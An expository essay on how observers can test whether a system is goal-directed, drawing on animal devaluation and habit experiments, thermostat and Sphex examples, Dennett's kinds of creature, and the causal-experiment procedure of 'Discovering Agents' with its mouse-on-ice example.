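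In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) tested whether chicks could do this. He put 40 hungry young chicks, one at a time, in a straight alley with a food cup they had already learned to eat from. Photocells tracked the chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction. For 20 chicks the cup moved twice as far as the chick, and for the other 20 it moved half as far.

Suppose the cup is 50 cm away and moves twice as far as the chick. If the chick walks 10 cm towards it, the cup moves 20 cm away, and the gap grows to 50 − 10 + 20 = 60 cm. If the chick walks 10 cm away, the cup follows 20 cm, and the gap shrinks to 50 + 10 − 20 = 40 cm. The chick can reach the food only by walking away from it. When the cup moves half as far as the chick, the chick can reach the food by walking towards it, but has to walk twice the original distance.

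Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup on each trial. For half the chicks in each group, only the cup moved, and for the other half, everything the chick could see moved with it. The table gives the percentage of successful trials.

| What moved | Half as far as the chick | Twice as far as the chick |
|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 99% | 35% |
| All the visible surroundings | 94% | 22% |

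The unsuccessful chicks were neither weak nor uninterested in the food. Some ran after it so fast that they slipped and fell. When Hershberger switched off the motor on the last day, the chicks from the two reversed groups reached the food on 97% and 100% of trials.

Hershberger took the result as support for a feedback theory of behaviour. On his reading, a chick chooses what it wants to see loom larger, and its muscles automatically do what normally makes this happen. The chicks were therefore purposeful in much the same sense as the torpedo. But their approach did not depend on its effects in this alley, since most of them kept walking towards the cup even though this drove it away trial after trial.

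A few details suggest that the chicks could adapt to some extent. When only the cup moved, they first learned to walk to a piece of glitter tape on the wall that marked where chick and cup would meet. Later they began turning towards the cup too early and chased it away again. One chick whose whole surroundings moved learned to sidestep with its head up until it was level with the tape, then lower its head and eat. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. But if it lowered its head too soon or too late, it chased the cup like the others.

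### Changing what the outcome is worth

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food looks purposeful. It may be pressing because it expects food. Or past rewards may have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, so that the rat now presses without expecting food. Both explanations predict that the rat will press the lever, so seeing it do so doesn't show which one is correct.

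Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated these explanations by changing the food's value while the rats were away from the lever. The rats first earned one type of food by pressing and received another type free. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. Such aversions are usually created by making the animal ill after it eats the food. The experimenters then returned the rats to the lever and counted presses. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

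The control group matters because a rat that has recently developed a food aversion might do less of everything. Both groups had an aversion, and later tests confirmed that the aversions were about equally strong. Only one group had an aversion to the food that pressing had produced.

The final test took place in extinction, meaning that pressing no longer delivered food. If it had delivered the disliked food, the rats could have learned to press less from the unpleasant result, even if they had not expected that food when they pressed. To press less without that feedback, they had to combine their existing knowledge that pressing produced this food with their new dislike of it. Extinction itself also reduces pressing, but it does so in both groups, and the experimenters compared the two.

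Experimenters can also devalue a food without creating an aversion, by letting the animal have its fill before the test. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice could drink freely for 45 minutes before each test. On one day they drank the flavour they had earned by pressing, and on another day they drank a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned. Each mouse went through both conditions, so the difference could not come from one group being greedier or more active than another.

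### Changing what the action brings about

Experimenters can also leave the food's value alone and remove the connection between pressing and food, which psychologists call contingency degradation. The animal still gets food for pressing, but it also gets food when it does not press, so pressing no longer makes food more likely.

Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, found a way to control this connection precisely. He trained 57 rats to press a lever for water, and for each second he set one probability of water if the rat pressed and another if it did not. The effect of pressing is the difference between them:

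ΔP = P(reward | press) − P(reward | no press).

Suppose a rat has a 0.05 chance of food in any second when it presses and no chance otherwise. Then ΔP = 0.05 − 0 = 0.05. To degrade the contingency, the experimenter raises the chance of food without a press to 0.05 as well, as in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, so that ΔP = 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. Food still follows pressing as often as before, so a rat that notices only this will continue, but a rat that is sensitive to whether pressing makes food more likely has no reason to press.

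*Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency* (2026) reports an experiment on mice trained to press for food. The experimenters stopped rewarding presses and instead delivered food at random times, once every 80 seconds on average. After eight days the mice pressed much less, but they went to the food tray as often as before. They still wanted the food and had cut back on pressing, which no longer produced it.

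An animal given free food may work less simply because it is full. To control for this, *Controlling one's world* compares two sessions in which monkeys received free juice. In one, the free juice was the same as the juice the monkey could earn, which weakened the connection between action and outcome. In the other, it was a different juice, which could make the monkey just as full but left the connection intact. The effect of weakening the connection is the difference in responding between the two sessions.

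A system can adapt to one change in consequences and ignore another. *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes* compared normal rats with rats whose medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, was damaged. All the groups began by pressing for food about 13 to 16 times a minute. The experimenters then made pressing irrelevant to food for some rats and made it prevent food for others. Normal rats gradually stopped pressing in both conditions. The brain-damaged rats cut back when pressing prevented food, but kept pressing at a high rate when it had no effect on food. An observer who tried only one of these changes would have misjudged what the damaged rats could do.

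### When an action becomes a habit

Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it responds to changes like these, and a habit if a familiar situation triggers it regardless of what the outcome is now worth. Christopher Adams showed in 1982 that the same behaviour can be either, by varying how long he trained rats before devaluing their food. After 100 rewarded lever presses, the rats pressed less for the devalued food, but after 500, devaluation made no clear difference and the rats kept pressing for food they would not have wanted to eat.

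Dickinson argued in 1985 that repetition alone does not produce this change. A rat that has learned to press steadily at a high rate seldom finds out what happens when it presses less, so it stops experiencing any connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets. As evidence, he pointed out that even short training can produce habits if pressing more brings little extra food. Rats with a choice between two responses can also remain goal-directed after long training, perhaps because switching between them keeps the connection visible.

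Other experiments confirm that long training does not always produce a habit. *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training* (Rescorla and Colwill, 1985) reports one such result. The rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* pressed one lever for alcohol through at least 100 training sessions, yet they still pressed it less if they had just drunk alcohol than if they had just drunk sugar solution. An observer therefore has to test whether a much-repeated action has become a habit.

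A habit may also serve a goal that the person still has. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor, lost in thought, who walks to the entrance he has used for years although he knows that it is closed for renovation. When he realises his mistake, he turns towards another door. His first choice of door was habitual, but his turn towards the second shows that he still had the goal of getting into the building. An observer who watched only his first few steps would miss that goal.

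### Trying to create habits in people

Psychologists have found it surprisingly hard to produce habits in the laboratory by repetition. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported a success in 2009. They trained 31 people, some for one day and others for three, to press keys for two snacks, and then let them eat one of the snacks until they were full. Those who trained for three days were less likely to stop pressing for the snack they no longer wanted.

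de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to show that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation, and failed each time. In the first experiment, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to the left or right wrist. One group had two practice trials with each warning signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the student, and continued to show both signals. Students responded 74% less to the signal for the disconnected wrist and only 2% less to the other. The extra training made no reliable difference.

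The second experiment used loud noises with 72 people and up to 96 trials per signal, and there was again no clear effect of training. In the third, 43 people earned pictures of coins until a "stock market crash" made some of the coins worthless. They had seen some signals 32 times and others 160 times, but more practice did not make them more likely to respond to signals for the worthless coins.

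The last two experiments repeated Tricomi's procedure with some changes. In one, one group pressed an average of 2,105 times during one day of training, and another pressed an average of 11,407 times over three days. Both groups then ate as much as they wanted of one of the two snacks. In the one-day group, pressing rose by 0.31 presses per second for the snack they still wanted and fell by 1.1 for the other, a difference of 1.41. In the three-day group, it fell by 0.26 for the snack they still wanted and by 1.65 for the other, a difference of 1.39. Sensitivity to devaluation was therefore almost the same in both groups, although the three-day group had pressed about five times as often in training.

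The participants may still have had habits. de Wit and colleagues found some pressing for devalued outcomes in all five experiments, but the amount did not depend on training. They also noted that three days may be too short to form a habit, since people in a diary study took between 18 and 254 days, with an average of 66. People may also form a habit but easily override it while they are paying attention to a simple task.

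In *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression*, Pool, Gera and colleagues registered their plan in advance and repeated Tricomi's procedure with more than 300 people in four laboratories. At every site, people pressed less for the devalued snack, and longer training did not significantly change this. When they combined their data with the earlier studies, the standardised effect of devaluation was 0.54 after moderate training and 0.41 after extensive training, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

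A further analysis suggested that people who felt little stress became more habitual with training, while those who felt more stress were habitual from the start. Pool and colleagues had not planned this analysis as their main test, so it needs confirmation. But if the result holds, averaging the two groups would hide a real effect of training.

van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits*, made habits easier to detect by giving half their participants something to hold in memory during the test. These people more often responded to signals for outcomes that had lost their value. The result fits the idea that attention normally keeps habits in check. It also shows that insensitivity to an outcome has at least two possible causes: the habit may be strong, or the person may be too busy to use what they know.

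People may also have knowledge that a test does not detect. *Kicking the habit* (2018) re-examined an earlier test that had seemed to reveal habits. Other tests consistently found that participants knew enough about the outcomes that they could have been acting on that knowledge when they seemed to be acting from habit.

A positive result is therefore easier to interpret than a negative one. If people stop pressing for a snack as soon as they have eaten enough of it, but keep pressing for a different one, it is hard to explain this without saying that the first snack was a reason for pressing. If they keep pressing for the first snack too, they may be acting from habit, but they may also be distracted, have missed the change, or have another reason to press, such as pleasing the experimenter.

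### Choosing what to change

We can test whether consequences drive a behaviour by changing what the action leads to, or how much the system values that outcome, and seeing whether the behaviour changes. The test only works if the change makes a different action better, because otherwise even a system driven by consequences would have no reason to act differently.

Suppose a firm makes a product for £2 a unit and can sell 10 − p thousand units a week at a price of p pounds. Its weekly profit in thousands of pounds is (p − 2)(10 − p), which is highest at a price of £6, when the firm sells 4,000 units and makes £16,000. If the government introduces a 20% tax on profits, the firm keeps 80% of its profit at any price, so £6 is still the best price. An observer who sees no change in price therefore learns nothing about whether profit drives it.

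Now suppose that, instead of the tax, demand changes to 16 − 2p thousand units. At £6 the firm still sells 4,000 units and makes £16,000, so the managers can't see the change in its current sales. But the most profitable price is now £5, at which it would sell 6,000 units and make £18,000. As with a rat tested without food, the firm's recent results give it no reason to change its behaviour. If the managers read a market survey and cut the price to £5, they are acting on what they expect the new price to bring about.

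If the people who set the firm's price have not seen the survey, an observer cannot infer their goals from a price of £6. They might still find the better price by trying several and comparing the results, which would show that profit affects the price through learning. If they know about the new demand and continue to charge £6, the observer should check whether something, such as a fixed-price contract, prevents a change before concluding that the firm is not trying to maximise profit.

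## Choosing the boundary of the system and the time it has to adapt

Whether a system adapts depends on where the observer draws its boundary and how much time they allow. When demand changes, a firm may keep its old price for a month, until the managers read the market survey, and then cut it. An observer who stops watching after two weeks will conclude that profit does not affect the price. An observer who studies only the firm's printed price list will conclude the same however long they wait, because the prices on that list cannot change.

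### The thermostat and its designers

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett describes a thermostat that "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing a switch will warm it, and so closes the switch. We could just as briefly say that a metal strip bends as it cools and completes a circuit. Under Bennett's unity condition, the goal adds nothing, because one simple mechanism explains everything the thermostat does.

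An installed thermostat will not adapt if someone makes the heater cool the room. But *Discovering Agents* points out that designers who knew about the change would probably have built the thermostat differently, for example to close the circuit when the room was too warm. The thermostat therefore adapts, and counts as an agent under the paper's definition, only when it is considered together with the process that created it.

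| What the observer includes | Time allowed | What happens once the heater cools |
|---|---|---|
| The thermostat | Any length of time | It still switches the heater on in a cold room |
| The thermostat and the householder | A few hours | The householder feels the cold and turns the heater off |
| The thermostat and its manufacturer | Long enough to design a new model | The manufacturer reverses the switch |

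Almost any object is part of a system that adapts if the boundary is drawn wide enough. A plumber who blocks a pipe with a rock would have chosen a bigger rock for a wider pipe, so the plumber and the rock together adapt to the pipe's width. An observer could confirm that the plumber does all the adapting by widening the pipe after the plumber has left and seeing that the rock doesn't change.

Widening the boundary can also change which goal we should attribute. If customers cared more about how a thermostat looked than how well it worked, a manufacturer might start to build handsome thermostats that regulated temperature badly. That would be evidence that the manufacturer wants sales. An observer who had taken the manufacturer's adaptation as evidence that the thermostat "wants" a warm room would have been wrong about both the goal and the system that has it.

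### A trained policy and its training process

The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, in which a computer program tries actions and receives numerical rewards. Training adjusts the program's settings so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Developers can then freeze the settings and put the program to use.

Suppose developers train a program to steer a toy car towards a charger, freeze the program, and then swap the steering wires. The program has learned to steer left when the charger is on the left, so it now turns the car away from the charger. If the developers resume training with the wires swapped, the program will learn to steer the other way. *Discovering Agents* therefore treats the training process as an agent, but not, in general, the learned policy.

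However, a frozen policy can sometimes still respond to what has just happened. Suppose the developers had trained the program on many cars, half of them with swapped wires. It could have learned to steer left for a moment, detect which way the car turned, and choose its next command accordingly. It would then cope with a swap within seconds, even though none of its settings would change after training. Similarly, MacDermott and colleagues note that people can teach a language model some things in its prompt, the text it receives as input. An observer who knows that training has stopped should still test whether the system can adapt in some other way.

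### Four kinds of creature

People can put on warmer clothes within minutes when it gets cold, but a species needs many generations to evolve a thicker coat. MacDermott and colleagues use this contrast to illustrate Dennett's distinction, from the 1990s, between four kinds of creature that differ in how they come to behave suitably.

Darwinian creatures adapt only by genetic mutation and natural selection. Suppose 1 insect in 1,000 turns left when it meets an obstacle, the rest turn right, and offspring turn the same way as their parents. Then the surroundings change, and left-turners begin to leave 10% more offspring than right-turners. The ratio of left-turners to right-turners starts at 1 to 999 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. After *n* generations it is 1.1ⁿ/999, which first exceeds 1 when *n* = 73. If the insects breed once a year, left-turners become the majority after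 73 years. An observer would find that the population had adapted, although no insect had ever changed the way it turns.

Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error, repeating actions that had good results. Dennett named them after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who argued in *Selection by Consequences* (1981) that one kind of causation explains the evolution of species, the behaviour of individuals and the development of cultures. In each case, consequences determine what survives or recurs. Skinner held that this kind of causation exists only in living things and the machines they make. He also wrote that natural selection prepares an organism only for a future that resembles the past, which he considered a serious limitation (*A New Preface to Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation). Learning from reward partly corrects this, because it can select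 new behaviour within a lifetime.

The parallel appealed to Dennett because it explains intelligent behaviour without presupposing intelligence. In *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, Dennett (1974) wrote that a psychological theory must not put "clever homunculi at the control panels of the nervous system". Natural selection already explained good design without a designer, and he thought psychology needed a similar process inside the individual.

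Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, can imagine the result of an action and reject the action if that result is bad. The rats in the devaluation experiments pressed less without first getting a bad result from pressing, which a purely Skinnerian creature could not have done.

Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, use language and other social tools to benefit from what others have discovered. MacDermott and colleagues think language models are probably Gregorian creatures, because they learn from human writing during training and from instructions in the prompt.

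In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) finds gaps in this scheme. One is classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food. Even the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, with 302 neurons, can do this. Such an animal changes its behaviour with experience, but not because of the consequences of its actions. It could learn that food follows whenever a lever goes down, but this would only prepare it for food, not lead it to press the lever. An observer who sees an animal learn therefore still has to check whether it learned from the consequences of its actions.

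Suppose an animal sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. It can learn to expect fruit on windy days through classical conditioning. It can also learn to shake branches through trial and error, but only after it has happened to shake one. An animal that understood the cause could see at once that it could get fruit by shaking the branch. In 2014, Alex Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows and two-year-old children a comparable problem with a puzzle box. The children worked out the new action from what they had seen, but the crows only repeated actions that had already got them food.

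Godfrey-Smith thinks that Dennett sometimes sets the standard for Popperian creatures too low, by including any animal that uses information about its surroundings to filter its actions before trying them, which even classical conditioning would satisfy. He thinks a Popperian creature should have to assess an action's consequences in advance, and he considers it unclear whether any animals other than humans do this, though some mammals and birds may. He also argues that learning from others is not a level above planning, since it is more widespread. For an observer, the four kinds are therefore more useful as a list of ways to adapt, each with its own timescale, than as a ranking of systems.

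### Whose reasons are they?

A cold room makes a thermostat turn on the heater only because someone wired the thermostat to the heater. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguishes between these two kinds of cause. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) describes the fall in temperature as the triggering cause, which starts the process, and the electrician's work as the structuring cause, which explains why the cold turns on the heater instead of the washing machine. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske gives the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, but the hardware and programming are the structuring causes of that movement.

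Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, imagine a friend whose garage door opens whenever the day gets warm. A thermostat closes a circuit that starts the motor. That explains what triggers the movement, but visitors would still want to know why anyone had wired a thermostat to a garage door. The friend may have done it to cool the house, to let the dog out, or as a joke.

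Dretske thought that reasons explain behaviour as structuring causes. For example, a rat might get food for pressing a lever only while a light is on. A brain state, C, occurs when the light is on. C starts to make the rat press only after enough rewarded presses, and it gains this role because it indicates that the light is on. A brain state that occurred at random would not have reliably indicated when pressing would produce food. According to Dretske, C now represents the light and is a simple form of belief, and the rat's desire for food is its tendency to form links like the one between C and pressing when food is the result.

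The metal strip in a thermostat also controls the heater because of what it indicates, but an engineer saw that it indicated temperature and wired it to the heater for that reason. In the rat, the animal's own experience made the connection.

Dretske grouped inherited reflexes with the thermostat's behaviour. Natural selection can explain why most moths of some species dodge bats, but he denied that it explains why a particular moth does. He took the argument from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but to explain why a particular child can, we have to look at how that child learned. On this view, an animal gets reasons of its own only by learning within its lifetime.

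The philosopher Karen Neander replied to Sober in 1988 that natural selection does more than admit and exclude, because it is cumulative. A complicated reflex needs many small genetic changes, and each new change is much more likely to complete the reflex if selection has already made the earlier ones common. A moth's wiring therefore does depend on what similar wiring did for its ancestors. The classroom is different because its admission rule does not help to produce the next good reader.

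Dennett also held that selection supplies reasons, which he called free-floating rationales because nobody needs to have thought of them. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest because this leaves it more food, even if it understands nothing about food supplies. Biologists and philosophers still disagree about whether such reasons give the animal itself a purpose. Desmond and Huneman describe an older tradition that regarded behaviour shaped by selection as "purposive in name only", and an increasingly influential approach that treats organisms as agents with goals.

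Ludwig raises two different objections to Dretske's account. First, if we were convinced that someone had come into existence five minutes ago, we would still explain that person's behaviour by their reasons, although they would have no history of learning. Second, a belief can lead to many different actions. Someone who believes that you have insulted them may insult you back, hit you, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want. A history of rewards that linked the belief to one of these responses would not explain the others.

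Selection and learning can both meet Wright's condition that behaviour occurs because of what it tends to bring about, but they differ in what happens when the consequences change. If dodging made moths easier for bats to catch, a moth with a fixed reflex would still dodge, and only later generations would behave differently. The five-minute-old person could change their behaviour at once. To predict how an individual will respond to new circumstances, an observer needs to know what it can still learn or work out, and how it acquired its present behaviour is only a partial guide to that.

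### The wasp that repeats herself

The digger wasp *Sphex* is the standard example of behaviour that looks intelligent until someone interferes with it. The female paralyses a cricket as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance to her burrow, goes inside to look around, then comes out and drags it in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, the engineer Dean Wooldridge wrote in 1963, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in for another look. He reported one case in which this happened forty times and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

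Dennett used the story repeatedly over thirty years, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that seems intelligent. But Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story to the French naturalist Henri Fabre and found that Fabre's results were mixed. In 1879 Fabre reported a wasp that repeated her routine forty times, but when he tested another colony of the same species, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts.

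Later experiments also gave varied results. In the United States, George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related wasp that changed her routine after four displacements on one day, four on the next and seven on the last. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' experiment, although his likely source described it in the same paragraph as Fabre's. In the Netherlands, Gerard Baerends found that another kind of digger wasp would repeat the routine up to twenty times before breaking off. The same wasps could inspect several nests, remember how much food each needed, and adjust their deliveries for the rest of the day.

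Jane Brockmann published the most systematic test in 1985. She moved the prey up to 15 times for each of 31 wasps. Twelve repeated the visit every time and ten broke the routine. Five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Of the 22 wasps that either completed the test or broke the routine, 55% would count as rigid. But this figure depends on where Brockmann stopped, because she could not distinguish a wasp that would have changed on the twentieth trial, as some of Baerends's did, from one that would never have changed.

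Repeating the visit may also be sensible. Some digger wasps turn round in the burrow so that they can drag the prey in, and parasites may enter a nest while its owner is away. Brockmann thought the wasps repositioned their prey because it can easily get stuck if they pull it in backwards from the wrong place. If another visit is still the best action, repeating it is no evidence that the wasp is insensitive to consequences.

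Keijzer suggests two reasons for the story's popularity. First, it suits both people who think human minds are quite different from insect minds and people who think human minds are mechanisms too. Second, its appeal may come from a habit of perception. In a 2003 experiment, Barrett and Johnson found that moving shapes stopped looking alive to people who could control them, and in the story the experimenter seems to have complete control of the wasp. If so, an impression of mindless mechanism can mislead an observer as easily as an impression of purpose.

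### Does the choice make the verdict arbitrary?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent depends on the choice of reference frame. On the definition they use, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that judging whether a system meets each condition requires an arbitrary choice.

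The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on how the person is using it. Whether a system is the source of its actions similarly depends on which causes the observer includes in the model. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with Mr Jones and his sprinkler. If the sprinkler broke, Mr Jones would have no agency in a model that contained only the sprinkler and the grass, even though he could still walk around his garden.

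Abel and colleagues illustrate the attribution of goals with a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C, which we could describe as wanting the room to be 20°C. On adaptation, they cite the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A policy that steers left or right depending on what it detects can count as adaptive because its actions vary, or as fixed because it always responds the same way to the same input.

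The question "is it an agent?" is therefore incomplete, but that doesn't make every answer equally good. A passenger on a train may be still relative to the carriage and moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track. The passenger's speed depends on the frame of reference, but once someone has specified the frame, the speed is a matter of fact. The comparison is imperfect because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, whereas Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically or proved their claim. They also leave open how to choose among frames.

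The same is true of the heater. If it now cools instead of heating, the installed thermostat will not adapt over one winter. The answer may change if the system includes the manufacturer and has several years to adapt, but this does not contradict the first answer, because the question is different.

Even the choice of goal has limits. Suppose someone alters the heating so that the broken thermostat's usual signal warms the room to 25°C. The thermostat will still send that signal, which counts against the idea that it wants the room at 20°C. We could say instead that it wants to send the signal, but then no change to the heating could count against the attribution, and we could predict nothing more from it than from knowing that the thermostat is stuck.

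Observers have more choice about what counts as adaptation. When the toy car with swapped wires finds its way to the charger, one observer may say that it has changed its policy, meaning the link between the charger's position and the direction the car steers. Another may say that the car has followed one unchanging policy, which takes into account how it responded a moment ago. They agree about every movement the car makes and about what it would do if someone swapped the wires back. They disagree about what to call a policy, and they can settle this by saying which inputs it includes.

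Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose a frame by how useful it is for prediction or explanation, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance. In practice, the choice often depends on the question we want to answer. Someone deciding whether to buy next year's thermostat has reason to ask how the manufacturer responds to faults. But to find out whether the bedroom will be warm tonight, they should test the thermostat on the wall, because the manufacturer will not redesign it before then.

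## Finding decisions and goals by causal experiment

Once an observer has chosen a system's boundary and how long to give it, they still have to find out which of its variables are decisions and what those decisions are for. In *Discovering Agents*, Zachary Kenton and five co-authors describe experiments that would answer both questions. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, so each experiment changes an action's effects and checks whether the policy changes. An experimenter can run the experiments on a real system, most easily a computer simulation, or think them through to check a model.

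### Causal graphs and mechanisms

A causal graph is a diagram of what directly influences what. Each point is a variable, and an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second even if everything else in the diagram stayed the same. In Mr Jones's garden, an arrow runs from the sprinkler (on or off) to the grass (green or brown). To check this arrow, an experimenter has to turn the sprinkler on and off. Only watching the garden could mislead them, because Mr Jones leaves the sprinkler off when it rains, and the rain keeps the grass green.

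The arrow shows that watering affects the grass, but not why Mr Jones waters. The experimenter therefore gives each ordinary variable a mechanism variable that specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism for the grass specifies how green it gets with and without water. The mechanism for the sprinkler is Mr Jones's watering policy. MacDermott and colleagues imagine replacing the grass with a type that needs less water. If Mr Jones then waters less, an arrow runs from the grass mechanism to his policy.

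Replacing the lawn is a mechanism intervention, because it changes how the grass responds to water and Mr Jones can find out and adjust. If the experimenter instead paints the grass green one night, after Mr Jones has decided whether to water, the colour changes on one occasion, too late for his policy to respond. In an experiment with repeated trials, a mechanism intervention applies to every trial, and the experimenter records the policy once the system has stopped learning. A one-off change applies to a single trial after that. The system has no chance to adapt to it, so the experimenter learns nothing about the system's goals if it does not respond.

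### The mouse on the ice

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not, so its expected utility is its probability of getting the cheese.

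A mouse that chooses right can succeed by moving right when the cheese is there, or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left:

P(cheese | right) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

If it chooses left, it can slip right to the cheese or move left to it:

P(cheese | left) = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30.

The mouse should therefore go right. The table gives the same calculation after various mechanism interventions.

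| Change | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese usually on the left (0.9 becomes 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Ice usually reverses the choice (0.75 becomes 0.25) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Both of these changes | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Ice slightly more slippery (0.75 becomes 0.6) | 0.58 | 0.42 | Right |
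| Position no longer depends on the choice (0.75 becomes 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
| Cheese on half the trials, wherever the mouse ends up | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |

If *p* is the probability of moving as intended and *q* the probability that the cheese is on the right, the advantage of choosing right is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1). At the start this is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Moving the cheese or reversing the ice makes one factor negative, so left becomes the better choice. Doing both makes both negative, so right is better again. An experimenter who only made the ice slightly more slippery would see no change in the mouse's choice, and might wrongly conclude that it ignores the ice.

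Now suppose the experimenter gives the mouse cheese on half the trials, wherever it ends up, so that its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. Once the mouse has learned this, reversing the ice gives it no reason to change its choice. It had responded to the ice only because the ice affected where it ended up, which in turn affected whether it got the cheese. Being in the right-hand square was therefore an instrumental goal.

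### From test results to a graph of agents

To test for a terminal goal, the experimenter starts with something the policy responds to, such as where the cheese usually is. They cut all of that variable's effects on others in the graph, let the system learn this, and change the variable's mechanism again. If the policy still responds, the variable matters to the system for its own sake. The mouse's position fails this test, while the cheese passes because it has no effects on other variables in the graph to cut.

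To test for a decision, the experimenter cuts the effects of the choice instead. If the mouse ends up on a random side whatever it chooses, an ideal mouse has no reason to change its choice when the cheese moves. Its earlier response must then have depended on the effects of its choice. This test excludes variables that respond to changes for other reasons. For example, a program that uses past clicks to predict which articles people will click on will change its predictions when people's tastes change. But it would do so even if nobody used the predictions, so its response is not a decision.

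An arrow between two mechanisms is a terminal arrow if it passes both tests. The full procedure has four steps:

1. For each pair of variables, including mechanisms, hold everything else fixed, change one and see whether the other responds. Draw an arrow if it does. The mouse example has three ordinary variables and three mechanisms, and so 30 possible arrows.
2. Apply the two tests to each arrow between mechanisms, and mark those that pass as terminal.
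3. Label a variable a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism. Label everything else a chance variable.
4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, directly or through other variables.

For the mouse, arrows run from the ice and from the cheese's location to the policy, but only the arrow from the cheese is terminal. The choice is therefore a decision, the cheese is a utility, and the mouse's position is a chance variable. If no mechanism responded to any other, the result would be an ordinary causal graph with no agents. A reverse procedure starts with a graph of decisions and utilities and works out which changes each policy should respond to.

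### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and his co-authors proved that their procedure produces exactly the right graph under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's, with at least one decision and one utility.
2. After any mechanism intervention, every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation, given what the other agents do. This requires it to know about the change.
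3. If several policies are equally good, an agent chooses between them by a fixed order, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Terminal arrows lead only into the mechanisms of decisions.
5. The experimenter can make each variable depend on its direct causes by any rule that leaves nothing to chance.

The theorem assumes part of its conclusion, that terminal arrows lead only to decisions. The proof shows that these experiments will distinguish ideal agents from ordinary mechanisms if the situation contains nothing else and the mechanisms do not imitate agents. It does not establish that anything that passes the tests must be an agent.

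The procedure can find a decision under weaker conditions, but it may then also produce false positives. The graph must still include the agent's goal or a variable on the path to it, and the goal must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to make changes that alter the best policy and that the agent can respond to.

### When the assumptions fail

The experimenter will miss a decision if the system cannot learn of the change. A mouse that gets only one trial after the cheese moves will still go right, however much it wants the cheese.

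Imperfect optimisers can cause a less obvious mistake. Suppose a mouse always heads for where the cheese usually is and ignores the ice. It responds when the cheese moves, so it seems to want the cheese. But it still responds to the cheese moving when the ice makes its choice irrelevant, so it fails the test for a decision, and the procedure finds no agent. Most people would say that this mouse wants cheese but doesn't understand ice. The strict test doesn't allow for that verdict, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) allows for degrees of goal-directedness.

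Arbitrary switching can cause false positives. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and one side also has a bell that the mouse doesn't care about. If the mouse happens to change sides after the experimenter moves the bell, but not during the control tests, the experimenter may label the bell a goal. Repeating the trials makes this mistake less likely.

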